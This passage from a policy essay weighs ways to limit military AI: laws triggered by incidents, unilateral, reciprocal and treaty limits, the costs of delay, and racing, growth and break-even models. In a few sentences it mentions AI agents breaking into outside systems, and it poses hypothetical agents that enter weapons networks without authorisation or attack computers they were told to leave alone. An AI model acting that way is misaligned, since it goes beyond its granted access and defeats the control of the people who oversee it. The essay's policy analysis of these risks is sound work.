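The historical cases only partly support this. No biological disaster preceded Nixon's decision, and no failed missile defence preceded the 1972 treaty. The landmine ban followed thousands of separate injuries a year, which campaigners publicised. Kritski and Almeida more plausibly claim that governments act when they *perceive* an extreme risk. A near miss can be enough. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

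A disaster can also make governments less willing to limit military AI. If an American AI system mistakenly sank a Chinese ship, both countries might agree to restrict such systems, or they might start fighting and lift every restriction they had. An attack that killed thousands of American soldiers would probably lead to demands for faster weapons, and after a nuclear war, few governments would still be able to learn from it.

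After disclosures in summer 2026 that AI agents had broken into outside systems, companies paused some training, and within about ten weeks there was a voluntary accord and a plan for an incident channel. No binding law had followed by early December. On this limited evidence, smaller shocks seem to produce quick measures that involve little sacrifice, and governments are likely to choose from whatever proposals already exist.

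The response to the Chernobyl accident shows why preparation matters. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents and the other on emergency help. They could move so quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects, which countries had been unwilling to make binding before the accident.

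Legislators preparing a law on military AI would first have to define its trigger, the event that would bring it into effect. A good trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to a network that controls weapons, or an autonomous weapon attacking a target outside its permitted area. "A serious AI incident" is too vague, because officials would argue about whether one had happened while the system kept running. Liao thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Writing more of them would help legislators choose triggers that matter.

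The law would then need an automatic consequence, such as a 90-day suspension of that type of system while investigators examine its records. The law should exempt defences that troops need under attack, and it should expire unless Congress renews it, so that a rule written in a panic doesn't last for decades.

Someone must have the power to declare that the trigger has occurred. The defence secretary might never declare it. Congress can't let one of its committees decide, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress must pass a new law to overrule the executive. Congress could give the power to the Pentagon's inspector general, but the president can dismiss that official. A stronger design would cut off money automatically unless the Pentagon certified each quarter that no such incident had occurred. Whoever signed a false certificate could then be held responsible.

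Much of this work is possible in 2027 even with a hostile president. The new committees can hold hearings, ask the Pentagon what a suspension would disrupt, and have a tested text ready. Diplomats could also prepare a draft agreement between Washington and Beijing. But people prepare bad laws in advance too. The Patriot Act, which George W. Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contained surveillance powers that officials had wanted for years, and many members of Congress had little time to read it. Publishing and debating a draft beforehand makes a bad law less likely.

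### Acting alone, in exchange or by treaty

A government can adopt a limit by itself, offer it in exchange for a similar step by a rival, or negotiate a treaty:

| Route | Speed | Cost if others defect | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Days to months | None if the limit helps regardless of what rivals do, but possibly severe if it gives up a useful weapon | A new leader can reverse an order at once, while a law takes longer |
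| Reciprocal | Weeks to months, if the rival responds | Usually small, because each side gives up a little at a time | Easy, since either side can stop |
| Treaty | One to several years, then ratification | Small if violations are visible early, and large if they are not | Usually requires months of notice |

Unilateral limits can be fragile, as American policy on landmines shows. Obama restricted the mines in 2014, Trump lifted the restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons lasted longer, partly because the army had destroyed its stocks and partly because a treaty soon followed. Limits on software lack that physical protection, because an army that deletes a targeting program can restore a copy within hours.

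Reciprocal steps can be quick. Mikhail Gorbachev answered George H. W. Bush's nuclear reductions of 1991 in eight days. Neither side had inspectors, and American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the cuts it promised. Small steps limit the loss from cheating. Suppose two navies each have 100 armed boats without crews and agree to withdraw ten. If one secretly keeps its ten, it has 100 boats against 90. If they had agreed to scrap all their boats and one had secretly kept its own, it would have 100 against none.

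Only a treaty can sustain limits that a state would abandon if it doubted its rival's compliance, such as a cap on training frontier AI. These limits are also the hardest to verify and the ones the current governments are least willing to negotiate.

A government can move from one route to another, as Nixon did. The United States and China could first spend a few months testing the rule that would keep armed uncrewed ships and aircraft away from crewed ones. The maritime group that met in Shanghai already discusses unsafe encounters, so it could work out the distances. Either navy could end the trial with very little loss if the other broke the rule. If both kept it, their diplomats could then write the tested rule into a treaty.

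## Weighing a measure against the risks of delay

A government has to decide whether a measure lowers the chance of a catastrophe by enough to justify what its armed forces would lose. Opponents of a restriction fear that it would delay their side in fielding AI until after a rival has done so, while supporters fear that if the restriction is delayed, armed forces will already depend on AI by the time it arrives.

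### The two costs of delay

**Fielding late** does harm if a war starts while an army is behind and the missing system would have changed the result. The cost therefore depends on how long the gap lasts:

rise in chance of defeat = chance of war during the gap × rise in chance of losing that war

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great-power war has a 2% chance of starting each year and that a country without a certain system is 10 percentage points more likely to lose it. Delaying the system six months for testing then raises the country's chance of defeat by about 0.1 percentage points, while giving up the system for 11 years raises that chance by about two points. The added risk of defeat may therefore be a good reason to reject a permanent ban but a poor reason to reject six months of testing. These estimates are too low if a rival notices the gap and attacks because of it, since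 the chance of war would then be higher than 2%.

Restricting an AI system is more disruptive the longer an army has used it. If the US Army reassigned the nearly 2,000 people whose targeting work Maven made unnecessary in trials, and Congress later suspended the software, commanders would have to find and train replacements, possibly in the middle of a war. They would ask for a waiver, and few legislators would refuse.

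The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy would build this dependence quickly. In it, the Department of War tells officials to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first planned it. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. After five years, an army might have few officers who had ever planned a campaign without AI. The strategy also requires systems built from replaceable parts, which would help the Pentagon switch AI models but not operate without AI.

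Armed forces have lost skills this way before. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars when satellite positioning seemed to make it unnecessary, then resumed in 2015, partly because it feared an enemy might disable the satellites. An army can guard against such losses by switching its AI off for some exercises each year. This costs little and also prepares troops for jamming and cyberattacks, but the budget review gives commanders a reason not to do it.

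### The argument for speed

In the January strategy, Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He argues that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the side that learns fastest will win. He wants troops to try new systems, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, an army that starts a year late loses more than a year's use of the system, because its rival has spent that year finding faults and training officers.

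Speed may also prevent a war. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a 2026 debate between two teams of Harvard students. The team defending the administration argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk, and that moving first is the best deterrent. It considered it too risky for the United States to wait for proper legislation, and preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later. The other team replied that innovation and speed don't produce security by themselves. The students argued assigned positions, which may not have been their own.

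The point about learning is the strongest part of Hegseth's case. Some faults appear only in use, and no complex system is perfectly reliable, so an army that waited for perfection would never field anything. But he gives no estimate of either risk and doesn't define "imperfect alignment". It could mean a planning assistant that sometimes ignores an instruction about length, or an agent that attacks computers it was told to leave alone. Most people would accept the planning assistant's fault in exchange for speed, but accepting the agent's requires much more evidence that speed matters.

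Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained US foreign policy, object in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the strategy measures success by how quickly the armed forces adopt AI. The objection is a little unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact", but he did make speed a focus of the monthly progress reports on his priority projects.

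Their historical evidence is more useful. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that each target needed only one laser-guided bomb. Congress's auditors later found that the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed. This is a good reason to distrust early claims about a new weapon, but it doesn't show that the coalition would have done better without guided bombs.

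### Whether a race justifies lower safety standards

Hegseth's critics also dispute that a race justifies accepting more risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that American engineers developed modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. One of its founders, Chauncey Starr, had worked on the atomic bomb, yet he proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

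Starr gave experts the job of estimating a risk and society the job of deciding how much of it to accept. The result is a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. Engineers then have to show that a system stays below the threshold in a particular use. On one common scale, a safety function at the lowest safety level may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%.

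Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use the supposed race with China to justify setting the acceptable level of risk themselves. These organisations also tend to test a model's general abilities, and a commander can learn little from such tests about whether the model can safely recommend targets under jamming. Speed could have the opposite effect to the one its supporters want, because a hastily adopted model gives enemies new ways to attack the forces that use it.

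They are right that nobody has openly set a threshold. But their complaint about technologists only partly fits the January strategy, because a Senate-confirmed defence secretary accepted the risk. He did not, however, give a number that Congress could debate.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Rejecting it makes sense when an engineer certifies a machine, but not when an army decides whether to delay, because an army that waits for better software keeps fighting with people and older tools, which also make mistakes. Maven's performance in Iran has also undercut their claim that military AI had no definable success, at least on speed.

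### What evidence would settle the disagreement

An armed force could measure the value of getting new models sooner by having several headquarters fight the same simulated campaign, half with this month's model and half with one a year old. If the older model made little difference to who won, the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for new models would have little military value. If headquarters with the older model usually lost, critics of the deadline would have to accept that slow testing carries a real danger.

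Testers can also measure the reliability of a particular system, but they need many trials. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. For less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000. If a new model arrived every 30 days, they would have to run 1,000 trials a day to finish the larger test before the next model. That pace is possible in simulation but not on a firing range, so the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

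It is harder to find out how a rival would respond. If China would develop military AI at the same pace whatever the United States did, American restraint would only give China an advantage. But if China is hurrying mainly because the United States is, restraint could slow both countries. A small reciprocal trial, such as the one proposed for armed uncrewed ships, would provide some evidence.

A government could not determine from any of this how many deaths to accept from a system's failures. People could agree on every measurement and still disagree about that number, which is why Starr wanted elected bodies to decide it.

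### A model of racing

Several researchers have built mathematical models of the choice between speed and safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus *s* is highest wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

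The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how bad a rival's success is for a team. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable anyone is, a team that lowers its safety slightly, by ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, so the extra risk of disaster costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

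*s* = μ/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More rivals and more enmity make the race more dangerous. With μ = 1 and the highest enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Knowledge matters as well, as the formulas show for two teams with μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
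| Their own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. The inspections in an arms agreement check precautions, while the teams in the model learn only about capability, so this result doesn't count against inspections. If each team could see that the other was keeping its precautions, they could agree to race less dangerously, an option that Armstrong and colleagues mention but don't model.

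The model fits a race to superintelligence better than it fits most military AI. It assumes a single race in which the winner's mistake harms everyone equally. When an army's targeting software fails, the army usually suffers most, so it has a stronger reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

### Models of growth and timing

The Stanford economist Charles Jones studied a different trade-off, between faster economic growth and the risk of human extinction. In the simplest version, by Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society should keep using a powerful AI as long as:

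yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < extra yearly growth

The value of a year of life is about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, and compares that with the annual chance of extinction multiplied by six. If the chance is 1%, the product is 6%, which is below the growth rate, so society should continue developing AI. If the chance is 2%, the product is 12%, so society should stop at once. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up".

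How long people should keep running the AI depends on how much they value extra wealth once they are rich. Under one standard assumption, they should run it for 40 years at a 1% risk of extinction each year, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction overall. If extra wealth loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. In a second model, where the risk of extinction occurs only once, at the start, a more cautious society should accept a risk of at most 4.9%. If AI also halved death rates, that society should accept up to 29%, because longer lives don't lose value as quickly as extra wealth does.

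The philosopher Nick Bostrom concentrates on those longer lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now increases life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

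A government can also wait while researchers make the system safer. In the model, about 2.5% of people die each year before the launch. If the risk of disaster is 20%, a year's delay lowers each person's chance of reaching the long life by about two percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile only if that year's research cuts the risk below about 18%. The best delay in this version is usually under ten years. In a more detailed version, Bostrom often recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

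The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). Bostrom denies that his models imply any particular policy. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For example, if a pause exempted national security, AI work might move from civilian companies to armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and a greater risk of coups.

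The growth and timing models are both relevant to a halt to frontier AI, but neither supports rushing AI into weapons, because military uses such as faster targeting don't bring medical benefits like a cure for cancer. Bostrom's argument also gives the United States no reason to race China, since the patients he describes would benefit whichever country built the superintelligence.

### The value of keeping options open

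Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that delay can be the best policy for a technology whose harms are partly irreversible. In an invented example, an army has a new system that is equally likely to be sound or dangerous. A sound system is worth 10 points, and a dangerous one does 30 points of harm. A year of tests would reveal which it is, but would reduce the value of a sound system to 9 points. Deploying the system now has an expected value of −10 points, while testing it first and deploying it only if it is sound has an expected value of 4.5 points.

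| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Field it now | 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10 |
| Never field it | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 |

Testing is the best option here, but people who debate only whether to field the system now or never would overlook it. Fielding it at once becomes the better option if the army can withdraw a dangerous system before it does much harm. If the loss were 0.5 points instead of 30, fielding at once would be worth 4.75, slightly more than waiting.

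A government that isn't sure a restriction on a military AI system is necessary can wait for evidence, but only if it will still be able to impose the restriction later. It won't be able to if its forces depend on the system by then. Limiting deployment and keeping trained people in reserve lets the government decide later whether to impose the restriction.

Bostrom reaches a related conclusion with a model in which a system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a disaster. A system with a 20% risk would pass four tests out of five on average. Even such weak tests improve the decision, because officials can launch early after repeated passes and later after failures, but the tests are useless if officials have already decided to launch whatever the results.

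### A break-even calculation

For a particular military measure, a simpler calculation is often more useful. A government should adopt the measure if:

fall in chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe > rise in chance of defeat × loss from defeat + direct cost

Suppose a limit on autonomous weapons would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and raise the chance of military defeat by 2 points. The numbers in this example are invented. If the direct cost is negligible, the limit is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is more than 20 times as bad as defeat, because 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

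Whether the measure is justified depends on how bad defeat would be. If losing a distant war cost 50,000 lives and a nuclear war killed 10 million people, the catastrophe would be 200 times as bad, counting only deaths, and the measure would easily be justified. But if defeat also left 20 million people under a dictatorship, and the government considered that as bad as a million deaths, the ratio would be less than 10 and the measure would not be justified. A government that counted only its own citizens' deaths might reach a different answer.

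The required ratio changes quickly with the inputs:

| Fall in chance of catastrophe (points) | Rise in chance of defeat (points) | How many times as bad as defeat a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Any ratio will do |

The last row describes measures that make a state safer without weakening it, such as keeping AI out of launch decisions. Their benefits only have to outweigh their direct cost.

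That cost is usually in money, so to compare it with the risks, the government has to put a dollar value on lives. US agencies use about $10 million per life when they write safety rules. At that value, a catastrophe that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion, and lowering its chance by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $100 billion. If defeat were a fiftieth as bad, raising its chance by two percentage points would cost $40 billion. The limit would then be worthwhile if its direct cost was below $60 billion, which is far more than the $31 million a year that 125 extra weapons testers might cost.

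In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so an average American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. That is more than a year's GDP per person. After accounting for how much spending could reduce the risk from AI, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $300 billion in the United States, is justified in most of his scenarios. It is not justified when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

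The calculation also connects with the racing model, which defines enmity as the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. A state that thinks a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as losing has an enmity of 0.05. Two such states that didn't know each other's capability would take full precautions unless dropping them all would help a state more than ten times as much as the largest possible lead in capability (μ below 0.1). States that race hard must therefore consider defeat almost as bad as a catastrophe, or doubt that their own AI could cause one.

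### If the rival reciprocates

The result changes if the rival accepts the same limit. Suppose the chance of catastrophe then falls by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, because both sides' weapons are safer. The chance of defeat rises by only 0.2 points instead of 2, since neither side has the weapons. If the rival cheats secretly, the original numbers apply. The required ratio then depends on how likely the rival is to keep its promise:

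| Chance that the rival complies | How many times as bad as defeat a catastrophe must be |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 75% | 4 |
| 90% | 2 |
| 100% | 1 |

Verification can help even if it doesn't make the rival more likely to comply. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of complying, but the state would notice cheating early and abandon the limit. Cheating would then raise the chance of defeat by only 0.2 percentage points, though the state would also lose the safety benefit. The required ratio falls from about 7 to 2. A government that doubts its rival's word may therefore gain more from better detection than from a firmer promise.

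### Where the method fails

Nobody can measure a fall of 0.1 points in the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. One expert might estimate 0.01 and another 1, which would make the required ratio 200 or 2 respectively. People who already favour or oppose a measure can choose inputs that give the answer they want. Careful modellers also make mistakes. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's work to cover pauses, then found an error in his code. Correcting it changed the recommendation in some cases from no pause to a pause.

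The best protection against a mistaken estimate is to repeat the calculation across the whole range of plausible inputs. If a measure is still worth adopting under its opponents' estimates, a government can adopt it without knowing the true probability. If the conclusion changes within the range, the calculation can at least show which estimate the two sides should investigate.

Counting the lives of *future generations* in full can justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction, because extinction would prevent all those lives. Jones leaves them out of his basic estimate of what to spend because valuing them raises difficult philosophical questions. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also sets them aside and advises readers not to fixate on his numbers.

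Caring more about the future can justify either more or less caution. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings unlimited wealth but no medical progress, and giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk of extinction from 7% to 3%. If AI also halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many future people would enjoy longer lives. Most military catastrophes would not end humanity, so the weight given to the future matters much more for a halt to superintelligence than for a limit on drones. Military defeat can also harm future generations if it leads to a dictatorship that nobody can remove.

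A measure that raises the chance of defeat may also raise the chance of catastrophe, because a government facing defeat might use nuclear weapons to avoid it. If that happened in one of every 20 extra defeats, a rise of two percentage points in the chance of defeat would add 0.1 points to the chance of catastrophe and cancel the measure's whole benefit. A measure that weakens deterrence could also make war more likely.

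Measures also affect one another, so a government can't simply add up their benefits. Suppose the chance of a nuclear launch on a false alarm is 1%, and each of two independent measures would halve it. The first removes 0.5 percentage points, but the second then removes only 0.25, so it may no longer be worth adopting. Other measures achieve little unless they are adopted together, such as a cap on training and inspections to enforce it. Governments should therefore compare whole packages of measures, including the order in which they would adopt them.
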